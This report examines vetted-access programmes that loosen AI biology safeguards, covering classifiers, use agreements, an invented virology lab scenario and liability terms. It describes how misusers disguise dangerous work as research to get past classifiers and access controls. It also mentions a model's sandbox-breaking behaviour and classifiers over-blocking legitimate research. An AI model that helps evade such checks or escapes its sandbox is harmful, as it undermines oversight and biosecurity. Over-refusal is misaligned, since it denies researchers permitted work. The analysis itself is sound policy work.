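# Use agreements, audit rights and revocation in vetted access to AI for biology

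## What vetted access to AI for biology is

Vetted access to AI for biology means that institutions and people who pass checks can use an AI model with fewer restrictions on biological work than the public gets. As of late 2026, two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, run the main programmes. Both restrict what their general models will do in biology because some of that help could be used to make a weapon, but they lift part of the restriction for laboratories and companies they have vetted. An exemption is the removal of some or all of the biology blocks for an approved user, team or project.

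### Why developers block biology

Much of biology is dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose methods or results could also help someone cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, a post of 7 August 2026 about the generally available model Claude Fable 5, gives two examples. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about growing the pathogen or purifying the toxin reads much the same whether it comes from a researcher or from someone who intends harm.

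Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, the group that probes the company's models for dangerous abilities, says that materials hold an attacker back less than they used to, because made-to-order DNA has become cheaper, reagent kits are standard and basic laboratory machines are easy to get. Attackers are still held back by a lack of know-how, which models supply. Anthropic, assessing its own product, says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the user could not find anywhere else.

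Anthropic had acted on weaker evidence in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with protections against misuse and theft, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help a "novice terrorist", so it chose caution without claiming to know that the model was risky.

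By August 2026 Anthropic was describing a different sort of attacker. It wrote of sophisticated actors who disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably keep active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Checking someone's identity and employer should stop most novices, but it does much less against trained scientists in working laboratories, who are the people vetted access programmes admit.

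### How the Fable 5 classifier works

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. It did this with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks prompts and outputs and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as dangerous. If the classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

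Anthropic places biology requests on a spectrum from harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use requests next to the harmful ones. The classifier blocks both harmful and dual-use requests. As a precaution, it also blocks a "safety margin" of requests on the harmless side that are very likely benign. At launch, this margin covered nearly the whole spectrum. Anthropic accepted this because tuning the classifier first would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

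In the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate safeguarded content from permitted content, and described benign uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment, retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use material. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

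The 85% figure counts fallbacks among all users, and Anthropic expects the improvement to appear in everyday health questions (such as what a lab result means), coursework and clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5 after the update, so a working virologist might well have noticed no change. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

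Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported in November that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. It would be a mistake to multiply the August and November percentages, because the August figure compares two classifiers on Fable 5, the November figure compares Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1, and neither covers the step from Fable 5 to 5.1.

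Better classifiers can go on shrinking the safety margin. I would not expect them to do nearly as much for dual-use requests, some readers of the August post might think, and there is a plain reason for the doubt: 

the fact that separates a good use from a bad one is often missing from the text. A classifier has the prompt and the answer to work with. It does not have the person.

Knowing a researcher's institution does not always settle whether the work is misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic published a long report on misuse of its models, which Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park* quotes at length. One of its five biological cases concerned a grant application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic was worried partly because the researchers looked like civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. In another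 case, Anthropic counted a researcher's plans for risky work on bird flu as misuse even though the researcher had what it called a "credible institutional context". Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic withheld the identities, and Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* notes that the company's claims about biological weapons met some scepticism.

### Who gets in, what opens up, and what binds the user afterwards

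An exemption raises three separate questions, and people often run them together.

Vetted access depends on checks on the applicant, so ordinary paid or subsidised access does not count. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 free or discounted seats to scientists around the world, but as of 27 August the company still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus-class models. OpenAI makes the same distinction in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, its help page for a family of models built for biologists. Buying a subscription does not give access, and a university email address does not extend one laboratory's approval to the whole university.

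Approval covers both a model and the filter around it. Anthropic sells its strongest model under two names, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted users, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the pair as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". The value of the looser filter depends heavily on the work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. A scientist whose work stays clear of safeguarded biology may gain almost nothing from an exemption. Protein design is different, because molecular design is among the tasks Fable 5 hands to a weaker model. Anthropic's protein design figures cover only unblocked models. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% at designing new binding proteins, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards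 off. Because these scores are so close, the filter may matter more to a protein designer than the choice between the two models.

Vetted access also includes rules that bind users after approval. The developer assesses a group on one date, but the group keeps changing. The rules therefore have to settle which members may use the model, who may read their prompts, what happens if the project becomes a different one, and who can end access and how fast. Most of these rules are in a use agreement, the contract terms that set out what an approved institution may do with its access and what it owes the developer. Some terms are already public. For example, OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind approvals to internal work by authorised personnel, and forbids sharing credentials or providing the model to outsiders through a product or service.

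A developer can vet applicants for months and then never check on them again, or admit people readily and monitor every query. OpenAI seems to make a similar trade-off between its two GPT-Rosalind tiers, since it monitors the lower tier more strictly than the higher one. It does not say why, but a plausible reason is that users admitted after a lighter review need closer monitoring.

### The programmes in outline

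Anthropic's exemptions from its classifiers date from the launch of Opus 4 in May 2025. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the company's risk assessments, lists access controls on exemptions among the safeguards for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5.

OpenAI followed in 2025 with a scheme for a few institutions that already had service agreements with it. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company reviews an applicant's biosafety and security controls and the intended use. It then lets its models give more detailed answers in dual-use areas while still blocking anything associated with weaponisation. An institution requests an application through its OpenAI account representative.

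| Programme | Start | Who may apply | What approval unlocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI special access programme | 2025 | Select institutions with an OpenAI service agreement | More detailed answers in dual-use areas |
| GPT-Rosalind, Discovery tier | April 2026 for GPT-Rosalind as a whole | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | Rosalind 5.5, with its own safeguards, for everyday scientific work |
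| GPT-Rosalind, Research tier | As above | The same organisations, after further review | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set, GPT-6 Rosalind Research |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | A small group of vetted partners at first | Fable 5's underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | September 2026 | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards |

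The Discovery tier covers "everyday scientific work", which means reviewing literature, analysing biological data, writing scientific code, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. The Research tier is for what OpenAI calls frontier biological work, and a group approved for Discovery needs additional review to move up to it. Approval is also specific to a product, so an organisation with GPT-Rosalind in its ChatGPT workspace needs separate permission to use the model through the API, the interface that lets a customer's own software call it. Laboratories at US universities have their own route, the Rosalind Academic Plan, which does not include the API. OpenAI also has a programme named Trusted Access for Biology Research, but its GPT-Rosalind help page does not explain how that programme relates to GPT-Rosalind access.

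Biologists got access to Mythos later than cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers did. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to those two groups at its June launch, in collaboration with the US government, and promised a broader programme soon. In late August it was still setting up access for biologists with the government and had enrolled the first participants. The Life Sciences Verification Program followed in September, and by November it was how life scientists applied for Mythos 5.2. Access was also interrupted. Anthropic's announcements show that Mythos 5 was unavailable for a period. The company later announced that export controls had ended and that a set of US organisations had regained access, with the US government's approval.

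Governments can get access by a different route. The British government is founding an AI Biosecurity Lab, a non-profit to speed up outbreak detection and vaccine development. According to the government's account of the terms, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer under the title *Great Britain*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with trusted access through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, trusted model access and technical support. Google DeepMind promises only that it "will look to provide" trusted access to its Gemini models.

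### A virology group, from application to exit

In an invented example, a virology group at an American university has five members: a principal investigator (PI), two postdoctoral researchers, a doctoral student and a laboratory manager. They are developing a vaccine against a mosquito-borne virus and want to know which changes in the virus's surface protein would let it escape the antibodies that the vaccine produces. This is a routine question for a vaccine designer, but it is uncomfortably close to the grant application in Anthropic's case files. It would trigger a fallback on Fable 5, so the group looks for vetted access.

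The university has no Enterprise agreement with OpenAI, so the PI applies through the Rosalind Academic Plan. OpenAI asks institutional applicants to verify the organisation, describe the research and its intended use, and review a set of statements before submitting. Suppose the PI's form is similar and includes an attestation, which is a signed statement that certain facts are true or certain controls are in place. The PI attests that the laboratory has biosafety approval for the project and that all five members work there.

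The next step is the agreement. In OpenAI's institutional route, a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms, acknowledge the prices and authorise activation, and this need not be the person who applied. In a laboratory of five, the PI may want to both apply and accept the terms, and the university's lawyers may ask whether a professor can bind the university. Suppose they take three weeks to decide and then let the PI sign.

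Most use is routine. The PI controls who has access, and the group uses the model to help read papers, troubleshoot protocols and compare protein variants. When a collaborator at a small biotech company asks to borrow a login for an afternoon, the PI has to refuse because the approval covers only authorised personnel. A postdoc wants to connect the model to the group's analysis software, but that would require the API, which the Academic Plan does not include. The group also learns that approval does not automatically include zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. Unpublished vaccine data may therefore be stored on someone else's servers.

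By the time its access is due for renewal, the group has changed somewhat since OpenAI approved it. A postdoc has left for industry, but her account is still open. Her replacement has come from a laboratory abroad, and the project now includes a second, more dangerous virus that was not in the application. Re-verification is a repeated check that identity, post, project and controls still justify access. It would catch all of these changes if it covered all four, but a check on identity alone would pick up only the new postdoc and not the second virus.

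Access can end when the grant does. The PI closes the accounts, but some duties, such as confidentiality, continue. Access can also end early if OpenAI's monitoring flags a run of queries from the doctoral student about the second virus. The company suspends access while it examines them. The student may have been writing a thesis chapter, but if OpenAI decides otherwise, it can revoke the approval. The other four members then lose the model too, unless the agreement lets the company cut off one account alone.

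## What the institution promises in a use agreement

When the virology group's PI signs a use agreement, the university takes on duties that an ordinary customer does not have. It must also keep following the developer's usage policy, a general list of prohibitions that applies to every customer. OpenAI, for example, keeps its Usage Policies in force in all cases under its special access programme for life science institutions. The exemption changes what the model will answer but does not change the rules on what people may do with the answers.

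A use agreement binds a single institution to what it said about itself in its application, including what it is working on and how it supervises its staff. A university can break the agreement without doing anything dangerous, by letting its application go out of date.

A technical limit works whether or not anyone has agreed to anything. Anthropic's classifier on Fable 5, for example, passes a flagged biology question to a weaker model even if the user has never read the terms. Developers can also turn a promise into a technical limit. Some of Anthropic's access programmes require the customer to let the company keep prompts and outputs. Anthropic warns administrators in *Turn on data retention for a workspace* that switching retention off removes any such programme from the workspace, the separate area of an account where a team works. Anthropic can therefore enforce that condition without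 an inspector. But if a laboratory promises that it runs background checks, the developer has to verify this or take it on trust.

### OpenAI's addendum, clause by clause

OpenAI has published one such agreement online. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the application form for organisations that want to use its mainline models for biology, and it includes a seven-clause addendum that becomes part of the customer's contract. OpenAI refers organisations that need its most capable biological models to GPT-Rosalind instead. The invented virology group got access through the Rosalind Academic Plan, so it might have signed a different agreement, but suppose it signed this addendum.

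The first clause sets the scope. In the second, the customer warrants that everything in the application is "true and correct in all respects". Such a warranty usually makes the customer liable for a false statement even if it was made in good faith. The person who fills in the form declares only that the information is accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge after reasonable enquiry. A principal investigator who has misunderstood the university's background checks could therefore sign an honest declaration and still put the university in breach.

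The duty continues after approval. The clause first obliges the customer to report "material changes" to what it submitted, which would let a university leave a corrected phone number unreported. The next sentence is stricter and makes failure to report any change in writing a material breach, which usually lets the other side end the contract. In a separate declaration at the end of the form, the signer promises to report errors "immediately". A careful administrator would follow the strictest version.

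OpenAI also defines this as a breach of both the addendum and the main agreement, so an out-of-date form from one laboratory could put at risk the contract under which the rest of the university uses ChatGPT. OpenAI may never enforce the clause this way, but a university lawyer has to account for what it allows.

The third clause limits what the customer may use the access for. The work has to be legitimate, beneficial and authorised by the institution, and the approved application has to describe it. OpenAI's list of work that may qualify is broad enough that almost any biologist could find a place on it. It includes vaccine development, genomics, quality assurance, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", presumably the checks that investors make before they buy into a biotech company. The description in the application is a much tighter limit, so what a group may do depends on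 how somebody worded a form months earlier. A vague description allows more kinds of work, but it also gives OpenAI less information to judge the applicant by.

In the fourth clause, the customer ticks boxes to attest to its internal controls and warrants that they will stay in place for as long as it takes part. One is a misconduct policy with reporting channels, such as anonymous ones. Another is a baseline of controls against insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access will abuse it. OpenAI's examples are periodic reviews of who has access, separation of duties for people in privileged roles, and background checks where appropriate. The customer also needs a named lead who watches for insider threats, responds to them and oversees use of the programme.

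A pharmaceutical company probably already has most of what the agreement requires, but a laboratory of five may struggle with separation of duties. Normally, one person should not grant access, use it and review its use, but in the five-person virology group the PI does all three. The PI could name the laboratory manager as lead, but the manager would then have to oversee their own boss. The university's security office would be more independent, but it would know little virology and might not recognise an odd query. OpenAI lets the customer choose the lead.

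OpenAI looks for similar arrangements in applicants for the research preview of GPT-Rosalind, one of its specialist models. Its application form, *Request access*, lists misconduct reporting, insider-risk controls and an accountable individual among the things the company evaluates. OpenAI also expects organisations to give access only to people with a defined, approved need, and to withdraw it promptly. These are criteria for admission, and successful applicants then agree to separate service terms. The addendum instead makes the controls a continuing warranty, so the university is in breach if its named lead retires and nobody takes over.

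The fourth clause ends by giving the customer 24 hours to tell OpenAI about suspected or actual unauthorised access, any misuse or compromise of the access, and "any terms violations". The last item is so broad that if the collaborator at the biotech company had borrowed a login for an afternoon, the PI would have had to report it by the next day. The clause does not specify whose knowledge starts the 24 hours, which matters in a university, where a student may notice a problem on Friday evening and the lead may not hear of it until Monday.

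The clause also does not promise leniency to people who report themselves. Some PIs who discover a small violation will therefore keep quiet, even though failing to report it is a second breach.

The fifth clause lets OpenAI suspend or end access, and the sixth requires the customer to indemnify the company against certain third-party claims. The seventh lets OpenAI change the terms with reasonable notice, which it can give by posting the new text on the form's web page. Changes take effect immediately unless OpenAI states otherwise, and a customer accepts them by continuing to use the programme. They do not apply retroactively.

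This is convenient for OpenAI, since its models change every few months and it could not renegotiate with every institution each time. It is uncomfortable for the university, whose lawyers took three weeks to decide whether the PI could sign. OpenAI could change the text the day after they finished, and the group would accept the change the next time it used the model. Somebody at the university has to keep checking the page, and the named lead is the sensible choice.

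### Limits that come with GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind to internal work. A company with separate API approval may build the model into its own research tools, but it may not offer those tools to customers, even as an agent (software that uses the model to carry out tasks for a user).

The meaning of "internal" is less clear for a university. One laboratory's approval does not cover other departments, so a sequencing facility that runs analyses for the whole campus might be serving outsiders even when it takes a job from another department in the same building. The facility would be wise to ask before accepting the work.

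OpenAI gives administrators settings to support the rule. In Enterprise workspaces, it tells them to leave the Rosalind model off for ordinary members and turn it on only for a role they assign to approved users. A member who has the model turned off in one role can still get access through another, and this can go unnoticed, so administrators have to check all of a person's roles together.

Some work remains blocked whatever agreement the institution has signed. In its special access programme, OpenAI blocks weaponisation and "other acute risks", and continues to monitor for abuse. A university cannot get round these blocks by authorising a project internally and describing it fully in the application.

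### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic at first admitted only selected US organisations to its Life Sciences Verification Program, by invitation, according to R&D World, and later opened it to applications. Its public guidance for approved organisations deals mostly with settings. According to *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, which covers Anthropic's verification programmes in general, the company issues a "grant" to the organisation. The grant does nothing until an administrator assigns it to a workspace that meets the programme's requirements and adds the approved users. Some programmes do not work in the default workspace, so the organisation has to create a separate one and decide who to include.

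Some programmes also cap the number of seats. If the organisation goes over the cap, every workspace with the grant loses access until the number comes down. An administrator who adds a sixth person to a five-seat grant can cut off the other five.

Anthropic and the organisation share responsibility in practice, since Anthropic decides whether the organisation qualifies and the organisation's administrator controls who enters the workspace. Cloud computing companies use the phrase "shared responsibility" for a similar split, in which the provider secures the platform and the customer secures what it does there. The arrangement is weakest when someone new joins, because Anthropic may assume that the administrator has checked a new postdoc, while the administrator assumes that Anthropic's approval covers anyone the laboratory hires.

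| Point | OpenAI's biology addendum | Anthropic's public access pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the permission | The customer organisation | The organisation, through workspaces it assigns |
| Who oversees users | A named lead at the customer | An administrator, within a seat cap on some programmes |
| Permitted work | Activities described in the approved application | No project-by-project limit |
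| Outdated application | Material breach | No stated consequence |
| Reporting misuse | Within 24 hours | No stated deadline |
| A condition lapses | OpenAI decides what to do | Access can stop automatically |

Before applying, a PI comparing the two companies can read the promises OpenAI requires. Anthropic's setup guide and its page on Mythos 5.2 describe how access works but don't set out such promises, though the contracts that participants sign may well impose duties about purpose and reporting.

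The two approaches also guard against different failures. A seat cap works even if the administrator is careless or dishonest, but no console setting can show whether a laboratory has a working channel for reporting misconduct. Neither a seat cap nor a separate workspace will show that a project has changed.

### When a vaccine project drifts

Suppose the doctoral student in the virology group notices that some changes which help the virus escape antibodies might also affect how easily it spreads, and wants to ask the model about this. The student has a good reason to ask, because a variant that escapes antibodies and spreads easily is the one a vaccine most needs to cover. But the application described work on antibody escape and did not mention transmissibility. Whether the student may go ahead depends on exactly what the developer approved.

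If the developer approved the whole university, a question about transmissibility is allowed. OpenAI requires a research purpose consistent with the applicant's institutional mission, and research on transmissibility fits a university's mission as well as any other virology does. Approval at this level is easy to administer, but it would also cover a chemist elsewhere on campus whom nobody has assessed.

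Approving the team changes who may ask questions but not what they may ask about. It would exclude the biotech collaborator but not the student, who is a member of the team. Anthropic's team plan for scientists, which offers cheaper seats but no exemption, uses this approach. Anthropic verifies the PI, who then adds the laboratory's researchers. PIs know their researchers far better than a developer can, but a PI with a deadline has a strong reason to add them quickly.

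Individual approval is a stricter check on identity. The developer would have to review the replacement postdoc from the laboratory abroad before she logged on. Individual approval would not address the transmissibility question, because the student's identity and post have not changed.

Permission tied to the project does limit this kind of drift from the approved work. Under the addendum, the PI could argue that the question belongs to vaccine development, which is on OpenAI's list, but OpenAI could answer that the application has to describe the activity and this one did not. The university may not have authorised the work either, if its biosafety committee reviewed a narrower project. The application may also now be incomplete, which the PI has to report in writing. If the student has already asked the question, OpenAI could treat it as a violation of the terms, and the 24-hour deadline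 would apply.

A cautious PI would stop, write to OpenAI and wait, which would hold up a student with a thesis chapter due. The addendum lets OpenAI ask for more documents as a condition of continued access, but it sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer.

Project permission is also hard to write well. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which offers free API use for defensive work, asks applicants who is involved, what they plan to do, when and where they will do it, and what biosecurity measures and access controls they have. Each long answer is limited to 2,500 characters, or roughly 400 words, which is enough to explain a vaccine project but not to anticipate every question it will raise. Research changes direction as people learn, so a rule that treats every change as suspicious would make the access nearly useless.

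The developer could instead approve certain topics and keep the classifier active for the rest. It might allow protein analysis but block transmissibility, so the student would be refused even if nobody had noticed that the project had changed. This catches drift without relying on the group's honesty, but only if the classifier recognises the topic. It is also the most irritating arrangement for the group, because the classifier would again block the dual-use questions that led the PI to apply.

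OpenAI and Anthropic combine several of these units. OpenAI approves an organisation for particular users and products, and its biology addendum also ties the permission to described work. Anthropic approves an organisation and ties the permission to workspaces, which is close to approving a team.

A sensible arrangement for the virology group would be team approval for everyday work, plus a short list of neighbouring topics, including transmissibility, on which the PI must get a fresh decision before anyone asks the model. The group would know in advance which topics needed a new decision, and OpenAI would not need to be told about every new idea in a vaccine project.

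### Whether a signature adds any safety

Use agreements are easiest to justify as a guard against carelessness. A postdoc might lend her login to a friend at a company just to solve a problem on a busy afternoon, with no harmful intent. A clear rule, with a named colleague responsible for it, will often be enough to stop her. This is a claim about how people usually behave, and figures from the access programmes would strengthen it.

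Agreements also create duties that would not otherwise exist. Without one, a university that discovered a stolen password might close the account and tell nobody outside, and the developer would never learn that a stranger had been using a less restricted model under a scientist's name. The 24-hour clause requires the university to report what it knows in time for the developer to examine what the stranger asked.

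Supporters can add that a breach gives the developer grounds to remove someone. This matters less in OpenAI's case, because the addendum already lets the company end access at its own discretion. The specific promises still help the university, which may find it easier to discipline an employee for a false statement on a form than for conduct that worried an AI company.

One objection to use agreements is that someone prepared to make a weapon will readily sign a false project description, since losing a contract is a small penalty next to the criminal ones that person is already risking. Some of the skilled attackers who worry Anthropic may have a real laboratory, a biosafety committee and a colleague to name as the responsible lead. If the institution is part of the plan, it can give the required answer to every question on the form, and some of those answers will be true.

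Defenders of agreements can reply that a signed statement changes what the developer has to prove. Intent is very hard to establish from outside. Tom's Guide reported in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* that Anthropic cut off researchers who had evaded geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work, although the company did not know whether they meant to develop a deadly pathogen. Under OpenAI's addendum, a false description of the project is itself a breach, so OpenAI can act on it without deciding whether the researcher wanted a weapon or was protecting an unpublished idea from competitors.

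Specific statements are also easier to check than good character. A developer can call the biosafety office and ask whether it approved the project. A liar acting alone inside an honest institution also has to deceive the named lead and colleagues who have a way to report their doubts.

The reply is convincing when an insider acts alone. It mostly fails when the institution is complicit, because the people who promised to report misuse are the ones committing it. The promise about approved uses will also help catch very few lies unless someone compares the approved description with what the group actually asks the AI. That comparison requires records of use and someone who understands the science well enough to read them.

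### Researchers with nobody to sign for them

Some honest researchers cannot make these promises because they have no institution willing or able to sign. Several complained on OpenAI's community forum in a thread called *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. A virologist in Taiwan described paying for a personal account because the university had no budget for an institutional one. The virologist said that OpenAI's safeguards had blocked a question about acidity inside infected cells, and that the company's automated help kept giving instructions for setting up a workspace. A doctoral student in the United States, whose department paid for a personal account, complained of being unable to apply as an individual. Another poster wrote that small laboratories often cannot get Enterprise access for administrative or financial reasons.

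These are unverified accounts from frustrated customers, but the gap they describe is consistent with OpenAI's published rules. An applicant for the biology programme needs a verifiable affiliation and the authority to act for an organisation, and doctoral students normally lack that authority. The posters' claims about Enterprise contracts are less well supported. OpenAI lets applicants without an organisation ID select "N/A", and its standard services agreement applies to customers that have not signed their own. Under the form's wording, a small university laboratory could therefore apply if it found somebody entitled to sign. Judging by the posts, this route is hard to find or does not work for everyone in practice.

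The other routes also exclude some researchers. The Rosalind Academic Plan is for laboratories at US universities, so it does not help the virologist in Taiwan. The biodefence programme is open to academic, nonprofit and smaller commercial teams, but only for defensive projects with a clear public benefit. The forum's first poster was particularly worried about scientists in Brazil and other countries where access to computing and laboratory supplies is already unequal. The virologist in Taiwan wrote of having to switch to other AI services, which is also a safety risk because a researcher who leaves OpenAI may end up with a provider that checks less.

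The American student proposed verifying individuals every year through a background check, proof of work in a biological field, an automatic search for publications and a questionnaire. This would resolve many doubts about identity and expertise, although the student admitted that background checks would be harder for colleagues abroad. It would not replace an institution's promises, because a person working alone on a private account has no one to divide duties with and would be both the named lead and the user.

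A department could fill part of that gap without buying an enterprise contract by co-signing for one researcher and supplying the responsible lead. The developer could then limit the exemption to the topics the researcher needs. The virologist in Taiwan would need a signature and some of a colleague's time from the university, which may be able to provide both even if it cannot pay for institutional accounts.

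## Who pays and who answers if access is misused

Suppose the doctoral student in the virology group breaks the terms of the approval and uses the exempted model to make the second virus spread more easily. The virus escapes and people fall ill. The student, the university and OpenAI may all have to answer for it, but to different people and under different rules.

The university answers to OpenAI under the contract because it is the customer. OpenAI's general services agreement and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* both make the customer responsible for all activity under its account, so the university cannot use the fact that the student acted alone as a defence. The student never signed the addendum and has no obligations to OpenAI under it.

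The people who fell ill have no contract to sue under, so they would sue in tort, the branch of law that lets injured people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully harmed them. The student is the obvious defendant but has hardly any money. Employers are usually liable for what their staff do in the course of their work, but a doctoral student may not be an employee, and courts often treat a deliberate crime as outside the scope of a job. The victims might therefore argue that the university itself supervised the student carelessly, and they could also sue OpenAI.

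Regulators can fine or prosecute whoever is liable under the relevant statute. Even if nobody sues, the university can expel a student who misused access or close the laboratory of a principal investigator who ignored warnings.

A postdoc who lends out a login breaches the contract and may face discipline, but there is no one to compensate if no harm follows. A leaking flask may harm people even when the group has done exactly what its application described and so has not breached the addendum.

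### What the indemnity covers

The sixth clause of OpenAI's biology addendum contains an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses from claims by third parties. The university must defend OpenAI and pay whatever OpenAI owes a third party, including reasonable legal fees, if the liability arises from "any use of the Approved Access Credentials" that violates the addendum's terms.

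The clause applies even if the university was not careless, and it does not specify who must have used the credentials, so a thief with a stolen password could trigger it. Neither the addendum nor the May 2025 version of the services agreement defines "Approved Access Credentials". A university lawyer might ask for a definition that excludes thefts the university could not have prevented.

Most claims would probably be mundane. Say the collaborator at the biotech company borrows a login and pastes in a business partner's protein sequences. The partner sues OpenAI for holding its trade secrets, and OpenAI spends $300,000 on lawyers before the case settles. The university pays because the approved application did not cover this use.

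The indemnity doesn't cover OpenAI's own losses, such as the cost of investigating the student or the damage to its reputation. OpenAI would have to claim those as damages for breach of contract. The indemnity also doesn't cover harm from use that complied with the addendum, but the general agreement may, because it requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the customer's inputs and outputs, whether or not anyone broke a rule. A university that negotiates only the addendum could overlook this broader indemnity.

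Under the general agreement, the party that pays also controls the defence. If the same procedure applies to the addendum, the university's lawyers would run OpenAI's defence after an outbreak, and OpenAI could take part at its own expense. Neither side would probably be happy with that arrangement.

### Caps that do not apply to indemnities

OpenAI and Anthropic both cap each side's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, but neither applies the cap to indemnities. The cap therefore limits what the university could owe if OpenAI claims its investigation costs, but not if OpenAI seeks indemnity for damages a court awards to a victim.

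| Point | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI, US federal version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third-party claims the customer covers | Use that breaks the agreement; the customer's applications; its inputs and outputs | The customer's inputs; use that breaks certain policies and restrictions | None |
| Third-party claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
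| General cap | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees |
| Does the cap limit indemnities? | No | No | No |
| Other exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, unpaid fees | None listed | The same as in May 2025, plus fraud and death or injury from OpenAI's negligence |

OpenAI has since revised its general agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists the new version as effective from 1 January 2026, so a university signing now should check the current wording.

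Neither developer promises to cover a customer sued by victims of an outbreak. The university could try to recover its losses as damages, but in an ordinary case the cap would limit it to a year's fees. A team with free use under OpenAI's biodefence programme may have paid no fees, which would make the cap zero if the general terms apply. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the cap for trial versions of its services at $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less.

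Anthropic's indemnity is somewhat more favourable to the customer because it excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of the agreement or violation of the law. OpenAI's addendum has no matching exclusion, so a university could have to pay for harm that OpenAI's own mistakes made worse.

### Why many public universities cannot sign

OpenAI exempts government customers from the addendum's indemnity if the law prohibits them from agreeing to it. Many American public universities would qualify. They share their state's sovereign immunity, so people can sue them only where the state allows it, and a promise to pay someone else's legal bills could bypass that protection.

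Alabama's rule is among the strictest. Auburn University has no discretion to sign an indemnity, and claims for damages against it go to a state board, according to its *Memorandum on Governing Law, Jurisdiction, and Venue* (2023). In Texas, the obstacle to indemnities is partly a constitutional ban on unauthorised grants of public money, according to the University of Texas System's *Explanation of Indemnification Limitations and Insurance*. The University of Illinois' *Contractual Liability & Indemnity* describes a ban on taking on possible future debts larger than the money already set aside for them.

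State laws differ a good deal, as the insurer United Educators warns in *Avoid Unfavorable Indemnity Provisions in Institution Contracts*, and the exception in OpenAI's addendum covers only the indemnity. A public university may have trouble with several other clauses:

- Utah law voids terms that the other side can change alone, according to Southern Utah University's *Unacceptable Terms*. OpenAI's right to amend the addendum by posting new text looks like such a term.
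- In Weber State University's *Indemnification/Governmental Immunity*, lawyers caution that a clause in which the university "represents" or "warrants" something may itself work as an indemnity. OpenAI's addendum uses both words for the university's attestations.
- Georgia does not let its universities give up the state's right to sue by accepting a limit on the other side's liability, as the University of North Georgia's *Prohibited Contract Terms for State Agencies* sets out. This could rule out the twelve-month cap.

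Universities often ask the other party to delete the indemnity clause, and some offer a narrower promise instead. The University of Texas System's *Review of Indemnification Clauses*, guidance on agreements with research sponsors, allows an indemnity only "to the extent authorized" by Texas law and only for the university's own negligence.

Another compromise is for each side to answer for its own negligence. East Tennessee State University's *ETSU Standard Terms and Conditions* (2026) include this rule but also require the supplier to indemnify the university for injuries and deaths arising from the supplier's work. If OpenAI and the university exchanged standard forms, each would be asking the other to pay.

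In April 2026, the US government's procurement agency approved a version of OpenAI's services agreement that drops the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI but keeps OpenAI's duty to indemnify the customer. A state university could reasonably ask for the same terms.

A private university gets no such exception. It would owe OpenAI an uncapped indemnity under the addendum even if its laboratory was no more dangerous than a public university's and did the same work under the same controls.

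### Who can sign for a university

The person who signs OpenAI's form declares that they have authority to sign for the customer and have obtained all necessary internal approvals. A PI who runs a laboratory and manages its grants may lack that authority without realizing it. At East Tennessee State University, for example, no employee can accept online "click-through" terms for the university unless its procurement or contracts office approves, and the university does not consider itself bound by such terms.

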